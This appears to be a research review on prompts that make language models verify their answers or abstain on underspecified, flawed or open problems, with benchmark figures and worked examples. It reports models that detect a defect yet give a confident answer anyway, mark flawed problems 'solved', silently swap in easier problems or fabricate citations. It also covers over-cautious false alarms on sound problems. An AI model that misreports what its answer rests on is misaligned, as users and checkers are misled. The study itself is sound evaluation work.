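# Verifier-aware prompting and false final answers on open or underspecified problems

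## What is verifier-aware prompting, and what counts as a false final answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on what came before. Developers train these models to respond helpfully to whatever a user types in (the prompt), and when the prompt is a problem, the reply tends to end with an answer. This works well for a sound exercise with a known solution, but much less well for a problem that nobody has solved, that lacks a number it needs, or that contradicts itself. In those cases, the reply can look like a correct solution even though nothing supports its answer.

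Verifier-aware prompting is any prompt wording that makes a model check its answer, report what the answer rests on, or consider how a verifier will check it before committing to that answer. The verifier may be the model itself, a program, or a person who has the solution. The method changes only the prompt, so it is easy to try. The model gets no new training or facts, so any improvement has to come from abilities it already had.

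The name has no settled use. A search for the exact phrase turned up no paper that tests a method so called. Researchers have usually studied the wordings separately, in work on abstention, self-verification, flawed premises or scoring rules, and the evidence for the method is whatever those studies found about its parts. (The similar phrase "verification-aware" belongs to programming languages such as Dafny, where a programmer specifies what the code must do and a tool checks that it does so. That is a different subject.)

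### Four kinds of problem

A solvable problem has an answer that follows from its statement and that people already know how to find. A good reply gives that answer, but if a model lacks the skill to find it, "I don't know" is a good reply too. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether a problem has a solution from whether a model is able to solve it. They train models to use one tag for a problem that has no solution and another for a problem beyond the model's ability.

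An underspecified problem leaves out information needed to determine a single answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025), a large collection of questions that a model should not answer outright, gives the example of a dog prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but does not mention the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight or gives only the rule of 5 mg per kilogram.

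A flawed problem has a statement that is false, contradictory or impossible to satisfy. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026) pairs sound mechanics problems with impossible versions. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but cannot pull down, and the loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. The sound version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, while the gauge in the flawed version shows that the same end dropped by 2.84 mm. Extra information will not resolve the contradiction, because the statement already contains one piece too many. A good reply points out the contradiction. It may also solve a corrected version, as long as it makes the correction clear.

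An open problem is well posed but has no known solution when the user asks about it. Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes is a standard example, since no one has proved or refuted it. A good reply reports that the problem is open, as far as the model knows, and perhaps describes partial results. A complete and correct new proof would be better still. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish underspecified questions from open ones by whether more detail from the user would make the question answerable.

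Three similar replies make different claims. "I don't know" is about the model. "This cannot be determined" is about the problem statement, and deriving a unique answer from that statement would refute the claim. "This is unsolved" is about human knowledge on a certain date, and a paper published after the model's training may have made it false. The user's next step also depends on the reply. Someone who reads "I don't know" might try a stronger model, which would waste time if the problem left out a weight needed to solve it.

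Studies often merge these claims. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), which covers solvable and unsolvable mathematics in several languages, a second model sorts the replies and is instructed to label "impossible", "contradictory" and "lacks sufficient information" all as "unsolvable". That label is enough to count how often a model declines, but not to tell whether it declined for the right reason. In Yang and Wang's test, gpt-oss-120b rejected some sound problems and some flawed ones, and the only reason it ever gave was the difficulty of calculating by hand, so it was right about the flawed ones only by accident.

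### A worked example: the undefined operation

Suppose that a problem introduces an operation ⊗ that "combines two nonzero numbers", never defines it, and asks for the value of

[(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)].

The example comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a study of models that fail to decline such questions. A plain reply might run as follows:

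> Take ⊗ to be addition. Then (1 + 2) + 3 = 6 and 1 + (2 + 3) = 6, so the answer is 0.

A better one names what is missing:

> The problem does not define ⊗. Addition would give 0 and subtraction would give −6, so the value depends on a definition I do not have. What does ⊗ do to two numbers?

The better reply includes a short proof that the problem statement does not determine the value, because two definitions both fit the statement but lead to different values. The same test works on many underspecified problems.

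The original exercise defined a ⊗ b = a²/b, but the altered version omits this definition. With it, (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 = (1/2) ⊗ 3 = 1/12 and 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) = 1 ⊗ (4/3) = 3/4, so the original answer is 1/12 − 3/4 = −2/3, not the guessed 0. But 0 would be a bad answer even if the missing definition had been addition, because a reader of the altered problem couldn't know that. The arithmetic in the plain reply is correct, so a model that only rechecks its arithmetic will confirm the 0. To catch the error, it has to check the earlier step, where it assumed a meaning for ⊗.

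### What counts as a false final answer

A false final answer is a definite answer that is presented as settled but is wrong or unsupported by any available information or proof. The 0 above is an example, but "If ⊗ means addition, the value is 0" is not, because it makes the assumption explicit.

Abstention means declining to give a final answer, with or without a reason or a request for information. Researchers differ on which replies count. Kirichenko and colleagues also include replies that express uncertainty, add caveats or answer only part of the question. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, allows for partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then guesses. Abstention rates from two studies may therefore measure different behaviour.

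The possible outcomes fit into a small table, adapted from one in the survey. The letters stand for numbers of problems.

| | Correct final answer | False final answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable problem | A | B | C |
| Underspecified, flawed or open problem | none | D | E |

Coverage is the share of all problems to which the model gives a final answer, (A + B + D) / (A + B + C + D + E). Precision is the share of those final answers that are correct, A / (A + B + D). Wen and colleagues call this "reliable accuracy" and use "abstention precision" for the share of abstentions that were appropriate, E / (C + E). When Kirichenko and colleagues report precision, they also mean the precision of abstentions. Readers comparing papers need to check which precision each one reports, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

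Suppose a test has 100 problems, 60 of them solvable. With a plain prompt, a model answers all 60, gets 48 right, and also answers 30 of the other 40. Its coverage is 90% and its precision is 48/90, about 53%. With a more cautious prompt, it answers 50 of the solvable problems, gets 42 right, and answers only 10 of the rest. Coverage drops to 60% and precision rises to 70%. False final answers fall from 42 to 18, and correct answers fall from 48 to 42. Lower coverage is not a loss in itself, since a perfect model would also have 60% coverage on this test. But a model that answered one very easy problem correctly and declined the other 99 would have 100% precision, so neither figure means much without the other.

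A false alarm is an abstention, or a report of a flaw, on a sound problem that the model could have answered. In the invented test, the cautious model abstained on ten solvable problems. If six of those abstentions replaced correct answers and four replaced wrong ones, only the first six are false alarms by this definition. Published counts are usually looser. Yang and Wang count every rejection of a sound problem, and the "over-conservativeness score" in Wen and colleagues' survey, C / (A + B + C), also includes them all.

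Two kinds of reply do not fit the table well. Liu and colleagues describe models that repeat themselves on an unanswerable question until they reach the length limit. These replies contain no final answer, but the model has not really declined to answer either. Yang and Wang describe a more awkward kind, in which the model mentions the flaw, solves a corrected problem, and then marks the original as "solved". An engineer who reads the whole reply learns about the flaw, but a program that reads only the word "solved" and the numbers beside it receives a false final answer. Yang and Wang therefore score what such a program would see, meaning the reported status or a withheld answer, and analyse the prose separately.

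### Four kinds of wording

The simplest wording asks the model to check first and then answer:

> Before you solve this, check that the statement gives everything you need and does not contradict itself. Then solve it, test your result against each condition, and only then write a final answer.

This asks for a self-check, meaning a check by the model that produced the answer, without outside evidence. The sample asks the model to check both the statement and the result, and the ⊗ example shows why each needs separate mention. Yang and Wang's instruction covers only the statement. It lists defects to look for, including missing, contradictory and physically impossible data, and forbids the model to solve a statement that has one. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) covers the result. The same model is given a question with a proposed answer and judges the answer True or False.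 This case is borderline because the same model does the judging, as in a self-check, but in a fresh call, and any checker other than the call that wrote the answer is a separate verifier. A different model, a program that runs tests, and a proof assistant are also separate verifiers.

A status field is a required slot in the reply, in which the model must choose a verification status, its own report of what the answer rests on:

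> End with two lines. Status: proved, checked in part, unresolved, or flawed problem. Answer: your result, or "none" if the status is unresolved or flawed problem.

The choice of labels matters because a model can only report what the field allows. Yang and Wang tested one version in which the model chose between "solved" and "cannot solve", and another in which it chose between "solved" and "flawed". If it chose "flawed", it also had to pick one of five defect types and write a sentence naming the flaw. Such a field need not include an instruction to check, though having to name a defect may well lead the model to look for one. The label is also only the model's own claim, so "proved" does not establish that the proof is correct.

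Under a stated scoring rule, the prompt includes the price of a mistake:

> A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and "I don't know" earns 0.

Let p be the chance that the answer is right and L the penalty for an error. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so a model should answer only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed adding such a rule to ordinary test questions, stating the threshold t and setting the penalty at t / (1 − t). (It mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, when the formula gives 3.) Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call these "open rubric" questions and give the correct figure. A model can apply the rule only by using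 its own estimate of p, so if it is quite sure that ⊗ means addition, a 3-point penalty gives it no reason to abstain.

A close relative mentions an outside check in place of a score:

> Write your proof in Lean. A computer will check it, and a proof with a gap counts as wrong. "No proof found" is an acceptable reply.

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step, so a bug in the tools used to write a proof cannot get a false proof accepted. This guarantee covers only the theorem as written in Lean, and Lean's developers warn that checking a submitted proof is meaningful only if the theorem statement is correct. If someone translates a flawed or vague problem into a Lean theorem that states something different, the kernel will accept a valid proof of that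 different theorem. Mentioning a check in the prompt also does not run it. The sample above could influence the model even if nobody ever opened Lean, and when someone does run the check, any error it catches should be attributed to the separate verifier rather than to the prompt's wording.

Permission to decline is the mildest of the wordings:

> If the statement does not settle the answer, you may decline. Explain what is missing or wrong.

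Wen and colleagues list short hints such as "Answer the question only if answerable", and researchers have added "None of the above" to the options in multiple-choice questions. These prompts allow a model to abstain but don't require it to check anything, so a model that hasn't noticed the missing definition of ⊗ has no reason to abstain.

In practice, prompts combine these ingredients. Liu and colleagues' prompt permits "I don't know", requires a reason in a fixed format, and forbids additional assumptions. The last clause, if the model obeys it, directly rules out the guess of addition. Yang and Wang first tested their check instruction and their "flawed" field together, then separately. When a prompt combines ingredients, researchers cannot attribute a change in the number of false final answers to any one of them unless they also test the ingredients separately.

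## How often do models answer when they should not, and why?

Four tests give a rough baseline for how models behave when no definite answer is justified. Averaging their percentages would mean little because the tests use different models and kinds of problem.

### Baseline rates

AbstentionBench is the broadest of the four. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and ran 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. The questions cover unknown answers, false premises, events too recent for the model's training data, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. In the letters of the earlier table, this is E / (D + E). A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was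 an abstention. It was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, so small gaps between models don't mean much.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of "known unknowns" to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, though no model led on every dataset. Average recall barely changed with size across the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The leading models did well only on questions whose answers nobody knows. That is mildly encouraging for open problems, but a model may recognise a famous unsolved question from its training text but not an obscure one.

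Most unanswerable questions in such tests come from deleting something from a sound problem. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses flaws that problem-writers introduced by accident. The researchers paid mathematicians and students to write new problems, and reviewers rejected some because they contained contradictions, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. The researchers kept 99 of these rejects as "refusal" questions. A reply is correct only if it identifies the problem as ill-posed, so a refusal that ignores the mathematics counts as wrong. Eleven models tried each question three times. GLM-5, whose weights anyone can download, had the best average at 49.5%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 43.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 41.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.6%, and Qwen3-235B 2.7%.

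Mathematical skill does not explain this order. On the benchmark's hardest solvable problems, GLM-5 averaged 9.6% and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 30.4%. GLM-5 may be better at spotting flaws, or it may just be more likely to call any problem flawed. All 99 questions are flawed, so false alarms are impossible and the refusal score can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the institute INSAIT that regularly tests models on new mathematics. In its BrokenArXiv test, the researchers take a result from the abstract of a recent paper, make it false, for instance by reversing the direction of an implication, and ask the model to prove it. The model passes if it reports that the statement is false or that it cannot find a proof. The results below cover 87 statements from February to April 2026 and appear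 beside each model's score on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing competition for school students.

| Model | False statements it did not claim to prove | Olympiad score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 14.2% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7% | 51.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 9.2% | 44.6% |
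| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 34 points on false statements but by only 3 on the olympiad, so better proof-writing is unlikely to account for the whole gain. Even GPT-5.5 claimed to prove more than a quarter of the false statements. The request makes this test harsh, because asking for a proof implies that one exists, and the model has to contradict the user to pass. Models might score better if they were asked neutrally to prove or refute the statement.

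*More Capable, Less Faithful* compares two prompts on 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing or contradicting essential information. The study translated the problems from English into French and Greek and tested six open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and two Llama-based models adapted to Greek or French. When told simply to solve the problem step by step, the Qwen3 models abstained on roughly a quarter of the unsolvable problems, and the others mostly abstained less often. Abstention rose sharply in every model when the prompt instead told it to examine whether the problem was solvable and to put either its answer or the word "unsolvable" in the answer box.

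That second prompt is a clear case of verifier-aware prompting because it combines an instruction to check with a simple status field. The gain came with false alarms, which in the Gemma and Qwen3 models were more common in French and Greek than in English. The model adapted to Greek abstained most in Greek, but its false alarms also rose sharply there, which suggests that the prompt partly made it more likely to decline regardless of the problem.

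The newest models in these four tests date from April 2026. Newer models can improve a great deal, as GPT-5.5 did, but the other results show no similar trend.

### When the model misses the defect

A model can give a false final answer because it doesn't notice a defect, because it notices the defect and answers anyway, or because it replaces the problem with one it can solve. A prompt has to fix something different in each case. Telling the model to look for defects may be enough if it missed one it could have found, but no wording will let it find a defect that takes mathematics beyond its ability to detect.

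Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, varied how hard the missing information was to notice. They made 300 elementary problems by joining the story from one problem to the question from another, so that a story about Paco's cookies ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. They deleted one numerical condition from each of 582 school-level word problems and a necessary premise from each of 58 competition problems. They also generated 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" The table gives abstention rates for six of the twelve models they tested. The last four are reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working at length, in a reasoning trace, before they reply.

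| Model | Mismatched question | Deleted condition | Competition problem | Undefined formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 46.9% | 15.4% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 98.3% | 44.0% | 15.4% | 44.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 55.7% | 30.8% | 78.0% |
| o3-mini | 93.0% | 23.7% | 11.5% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 57.0% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 18.0% |

Across the first three columns, abstention falls as the gap gets harder to see, as one would expect if the main obstacle were noticing it. GPT-4o nearly always abstains on the pencil questions, but it answers more than half of the problems with deleted conditions and most of the competition problems with gaps. The competition set is small, so its figures are rough. The formulas do not fit the pattern. Seeing that a and b have no values takes no advanced mathematics, yet DeepSeek R1 abstained on only 6% of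 the formulas, so some of its failures must have another cause.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, searched reasoning traces for signs that models notice missing information. They built 1,311 incomplete problems. Some lack a premise, as in "A bicycle is traveling. What is the bicycle's speed expressed in inches per second?" Others lack a question, so the model receives only the statement that a bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute. They gave the problems to five reasoning models, once with no instructions and once with an invitation to ask for any information they needed. For DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Plus, whose traces were available, another model judged whether each failed attempt showed any recognition of the need to ask the user a question.

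When the question was missing, models recognized this in only 1% to 5% of their failed attempts. In more than 90% of them, they made up a question and answered it.

The effect of the invitation complicates that reading. On problems with a missing question drawn from MATH 500, a standard set of competition problems, DeepSeek R1 asked for clarification about 4% of the time without the invitation and 49% with it. The invitation only permitted a question and fixed how the reply should begin. It did not tell the model to check for a missing question or suggest that one might be missing. Either the permission made the model look for a gap it would otherwise have missed, or the model had already noticed the gap but wrote nothing that the judge would count. In both cases, a few words in the prompt prevented many of the failures that had looked like an inability to notice the gap.

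Even when invited to ask for missing information, the five models that Huang and colleagues tested did so on only half of the incomplete problems overall, up from about a quarter without the invitation. The models also asked less often as the original problem got harder.

### When the model notices and answers anyway

When DeepSeek R1 was asked for the value of *a* with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens (the word pieces in which a model produces text) and then answered 2. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models typically wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing as when the problem was complete. DeepSeek R1 averaged 3,246 tokens on problems with a deleted condition and 1,226 on the complete versions. GPT-4o wrote about 200 tokens in either case.

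The extra text often expressed doubt. A reasoning model would note early on that something was missing, but it did not act on this. Instead, it would reread the question, guess what the user meant, and start again. Longer thinking gave it more chances both to stop and ask and to settle on an assumption.

Kirichenko and colleagues found the same mismatch between traces and replies. When they gave their judge the traces as well as the final answers, it detected more expressions of uncertainty, but the precision of abstention fell. One of their two reasoning models, s1.1, had learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work at length, so its traces also contained doubts about problems with no defects. A doubt in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model has found a real defect.

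Huang and colleagues used a stricter count. They found that when a premise was missing and the model failed to ask for it, the model had recognised the need to ask in its trace in 19% to 28% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. In one example the model concluded in its trace that asking was the best approach, drafted the question, and then gave a final answer anyway. Under a looser definition, about three quarters of the failed attempts included steps that dealt with the gap in some way, such as proposing a value for the missing quantity, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model had noticed. That seems too generous, since a model can fill a gap out of habit without noticing it. Still, the figure of roughly 20% is a cautious estimate for two models, and the true figure could be a good deal larger, because the judge read only the first ten steps of the longer traces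 and would have missed any recognition that came later.

Liu and colleagues tested five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Although the prompt permitted "I don't know", the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems in SUM, a dataset built by damaging competition-style problems, and on 31% to 82% of a set of easier word problems. For each failure, the researchers cut the reasoning off at various points and demanded an immediate answer. Of the attempts that had looped until they reached the length limit, more than half gave a correct "I don't know" at one or more of these points. Attempts that had ended in an invented answer did so less often, though still in a notable share of cases.

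The researchers also asked the interrupted models to explain why the question was unanswerable, and the explanations were often right. This evidence is less persuasive because the request reveals that the problem has a defect, and finding a known defect is easier than suspecting one unprompted.

Liu and colleagues' other evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from the numbers a model computes internally. They trained the probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes got better at telling the two apart as the reasoning went on, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time. Yet some of the same models abstained on less than a quarter of the unanswerable problems.

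The probe's success shows that information about the defect is present in the model's internal signals, but not that the model can use it. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples, and the model had no such help in using those signals. The probe might also pick up side effects of a damaged problem, such as repetitive reasoning, rather than a sign that the model detected the damage.

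The researchers' intervention gives better support for their view. They monitored these signals while a model worked and steered it towards abstaining when the signals indicated an unanswerable problem. Abstention on SUM rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on the answerable problems changed by no more than 2.5 points in any of the five models. If the signals did not help distinguish unanswerable problems from answerable ones, this steering should have made the models lose many more correct answers.

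The multilingual study also used probes, and changed only the prompt between runs. It measured how often the probe's verdict on an unsolvable problem agreed with what the model wrote. For Gemma 4 on English problems, agreement was 27% with the plain prompt and 76% with the prompt that mentioned solvability. For the larger Qwen3 model, it rose from 51% to 80%. For Llama 3.1 8B, by far the weakest of the three at solving the sound problems, it rose only from 40% to 51%. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, since the probe and the reply can both be wrong. The pattern fits the idea that a prompt helps a model act on what it has already detected, and helps less when the model has detected little.

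AbstentionBench reports a similar result. Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, that described when the model should abstain. It raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. They doubt that the prompt fixes the models' basic weakness in reasoning about uncertainty, and they are probably right, but it is still useful for a user who wants fewer false final answers.

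The reason models answer despite their own doubt is less certain. One plausible explanation is that the usual grading gives an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower the score. Liu and colleagues found that models produced "I don't know" with lower confidence in failed attempts than in successful ones. This is compatible with a learned preference for answering but doesn't show where such a preference would come from.

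### When the model solves a different problem

A model that reads ⊗ as addition has changed the problem. The user can usually see this in such a short exercise, but in a long research proof the substitution may be in one sentence among hundreds.

First Proof is a set of ten questions that came up in mathematicians' own research and whose answers had never been made public. The strongest public AI systems failed on nearly all of them, producing long, well-organised but wrong proofs instead of reporting that they had failed. The mathematicians who posed the questions described what went wrong in each case. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) derives four types of failure from these descriptions.

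In a silent reformulation, the model solves an easier, related problem and presents the result as a solution to the original. One problem required a Markov chain, a random process that moves between states, with a particular long-run distribution. It excluded trivial constructions that use this distribution to set the rates of movement. The model offered a Metropolis–Hastings chain, a textbook method that sets the rates in this way. In other runs, it replaced the special polynomials in the problem with better-known ones, and so answered a question that mathematicians had already settled.

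A smuggled premise is a claim that the argument depends on but that the model states as background knowledge, without proof or citation. One question asked whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that both give probability zero to the same events. The correct answer is no. The model began by asserting that the measure is equivalent to a simpler one, called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and reasoned validly from it to the wrong answer. The assertion is false in three dimensions, and that failure was the difficulty in the question. Smuggling in such a premise is close to a change of problem, because little difficulty remains once the premise is granted.

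The other two types have less to do with substitution. With a fabricated citation, the model supports a step by citing a lemma or paper that does not exist. With a local-to-global gap, it gets each piece of an argument right but never checks that the pieces fit together. In one proof, the model showed how to smooth a surface near each of its corners but did not check whether the smoothings were compatible where they met.

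Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight new proofs for three of the ten questions. None was correct. An automatic search matched 16 of the proofs' 22 citations to real papers. The other six remained unresolved, and none was confirmed as an invention. When the researchers read the proofs by hand, they found at least one smuggled premise in each. They also tried a tool that searches for phrases such as "well-known" or "standard argument" and has a second model judge whether the claim needed support. All five claims it flagged were smuggled premises, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model had used no such phrase. It had, for example, applied a real theorem where the theorem's conditions did not hold, or carried over a calculation that was valid only in a simpler setting.

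Eight proofs are too few to show how common each failure is. The researchers chose the three questions because the earlier accounts had linked them to fabricated citations or smuggled premises, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is weaker than the systems that First Proof tested. The audit had no tool for finding silent reformulations or local-to-global gaps. It does show that a proof can have real references and still rest on an unsupported claim, so checking the references is not enough to establish that the proof is sound.

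As with the arithmetic in the ⊗ example, asking a model to recheck its steps will not expose a premise it assumed without proof. A better prompt would ask the model to list every claim it used without proof, give the conditions of each named theorem, and compare the statement it proved with the one the user gave. Even then, the model would have to recognise that the premise needed proof, and in the field-theory example it had already misclassified a false claim as a standard result.

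### Does training for reasoning make the problem worse?

AbstentionBench reports that reasoning fine-tuning, the extra training that turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model, lowered abstention by 24% on average. Kirichenko and colleagues compared each reasoning model with the model it was built from, which helps isolate the effect of the training, but they had only two pairs: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects the extra training was meant to improve.

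Two more experiments in the same work support the finding. When the researchers let s1.1 think for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but it abstained about as often on one set of word problems and less often on another. The same experiment with o1 gave mixed results. The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The model abstained less after the last stage, which rewarded it for answers that a program could check.

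Fan and colleagues had tested the second pair, s1.1 and Qwen 2.5, on their own problems a few months earlier. In the table above, s1.1 abstained far less than Qwen 2.5 on three of the four sets and equally often on the competition problems, which is good independent support for the result on that pair. But o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o on all four sets, so being a reasoning model does not by itself make a model worse at abstaining. The o1 comparison is less controlled, since the two models may differ in much more than their training for reasoning.

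Huang and colleagues tested whether training could teach a model to ask for missing information. They trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter base model on the same mix of complete and incomplete problems. The first copy learned from final replies only, and the second from replies and the reasoning behind them. On MATH 500 problems with a missing premise, the first copy asked for information 78% of the time and the second 57%. The second copy solved more of the complete problems (81% against 73%) and made fewer unnecessary requests for information (1.2% against 4.1%). Some of the gap on incomplete problems may therefore reflect a lower tendency to ask in general rather than a weaker ability to detect missing premises.

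Letting models reason longer has not reliably helped either. Son and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B from medium to high and measured the share of questions on which at least one of three attempts succeeded. This share rose from 18.5% to 26.5% on the hard solvable problems but fell from 60.6% to 52.5% on the refusal questions. It partly recovered, to 55.6%, when they also allowed much longer replies. The initial fall was only eight of the 99 refusal questions, too few to conclude that extra effort did harm, but there was no sign that it helped on those questions.

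Work from 2026 suggests that models answer when they should not because of what their training rewards. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) were concerned that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some replies over others, can encourage guessing on unanswerable questions. In *Abstain-R1*, they also rewarded the model for declining such questions and naming what was missing. Their 3-billion-parameter model got better at both and still did well on answerable questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a reward that favours stopping once the model has detected missing information, and about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how much the reward alone can change how often a model abstains, using school-level problems that all have answers. After training with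 a small penalty for errors, a 1.5-billion-parameter model abstained on 1% to 3% of them. With a penalty sixteen times larger, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

Later work thus supports the drop for some open-weight models, but not for reasoning models in general. The 24% figure is an average over two reasoning models from early 2025. Applying it to a current model without testing that model would be a mistake, particularly given the large jump between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which MathArena ran at the same reasoning-effort setting.

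## Can a model catch its own wrong answers when asked to check them?

A model's internal signals and unfinished reasoning often contain evidence of a defect that its reply ignores. Asking the model to check its answer is the obvious way to bring that evidence out. The benefit of such a self-check depends on three numbers: the share of candidate answers that are correct (p), the share of correct candidates that the check accepts (a), and the share of wrong candidates that it accepts (b). If the model gives only the answers that pass, their precision is

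pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

A check with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. On a problem set where 60 of 100 candidates are correct, it accepts 54 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so precision is 87%. On a harder set where only 10 of 100 are correct, it accepts 9 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so precision is 33%. Precision falls, even though the check is equally good in both cases, because the harder set has nine wrong answers for every correct one.

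The check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a/b, which is 4.5 here. If a equals b, the check only lowers coverage. Reaching 87% precision on the harder set would require b to fall to about 1.5% if a stayed the same. p is likely to be very low on hard open problems, and it is zero by definition on flawed and underspecified ones. No check can raise precision when p is zero, but one with b = 0.2 would still stop 80 of every 100 false final answers.

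Most studies of self-checking make the model answer again after a rejection and measure the accuracy of the final answers, not how often the model catches its wrong ones. If the model always answers, higher accuracy on solvable problems means fewer false final answers. But that gain comes from finding the right answer, which is impossible if the problem has none. Accuracy also doesn't rise when a check makes the model withhold a wrong answer that it can't replace with a right one.

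### Asking for a verdict: P(True)

The most direct self-check is to show the model its own answer in a fresh call and ask for the True-or-False judgement described earlier. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied a version called P(True), which scores an answer by the probability the model assigns to "True". A user can then set a threshold and withhold answers that score below it.

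The researchers tested this with models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, school word problems and short programs. In the main test, the prompt included 20 worked examples and several other answers the model had given to the same question. Answers that the largest model rated as more than 50% likely to be correct were right more often than its answers overall, so keeping only those answers would improve precision. Showing the models their other answers helped them judge the one being checked. Without worked examples, their probabilities matched the true success rates less well, and they tended to overrate their own answers.

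A later comparison was much less favourable to P(True). In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested it against cross-model perplexity, which doesn't require a model to give a verdict. They fed one model's answer to a second model and recorded the probability that the second model gave to each token. Cross-model perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so it is high when the second model gives the answer's tokens low probabilities. For example, Llama 3 8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave "1942" a low probability, a sign that the answer might be wrong.

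Each signal's score is how often it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On three sets of knowledge questions, P(True) scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and cross-model perplexity scored between 0.68 and 0.76. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they scored 0.60 and 0.62.

The setup put P(True) at a disadvantage. Gorbett and Jana took the judgment from the second model instead of the one that wrote the answer. The second model had to judge in a single pass, without reasoning, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The result shows that an instant yes or no from a small model contains little information, but a reasoning model that works through its own answer could do much better. In the same experiment, having the second model solve the problem and comparing the two answers scored 0.90 on GSM8K. For mathematics, solving the problem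 again may therefore be a much better check than asking a model to judge the first answer.

### Splitting the answer into questions: Chain-of-Verification

Chain-of-Verification replaces the overall verdict with a series of small factual questions. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues illustrate it in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) with a request for politicians born in New York. The model drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton, then writes and answers questions that test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" The answer is Chicago, so the model drops her from the final list. The method relies on models often answering a short question correctly even when they got the same fact wrong in a long list.

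The researchers varied how much the model could see when it answered the questions. In the joint version, it writes and answers them in one prompt, with the draft still in view, and tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. The two-step version puts the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so that the answers can't influence each other either. These are the results for Llama 65B on 56 requests for people of a given profession born in a given city:

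| Method | Correct entries per list | Wrong entries per list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

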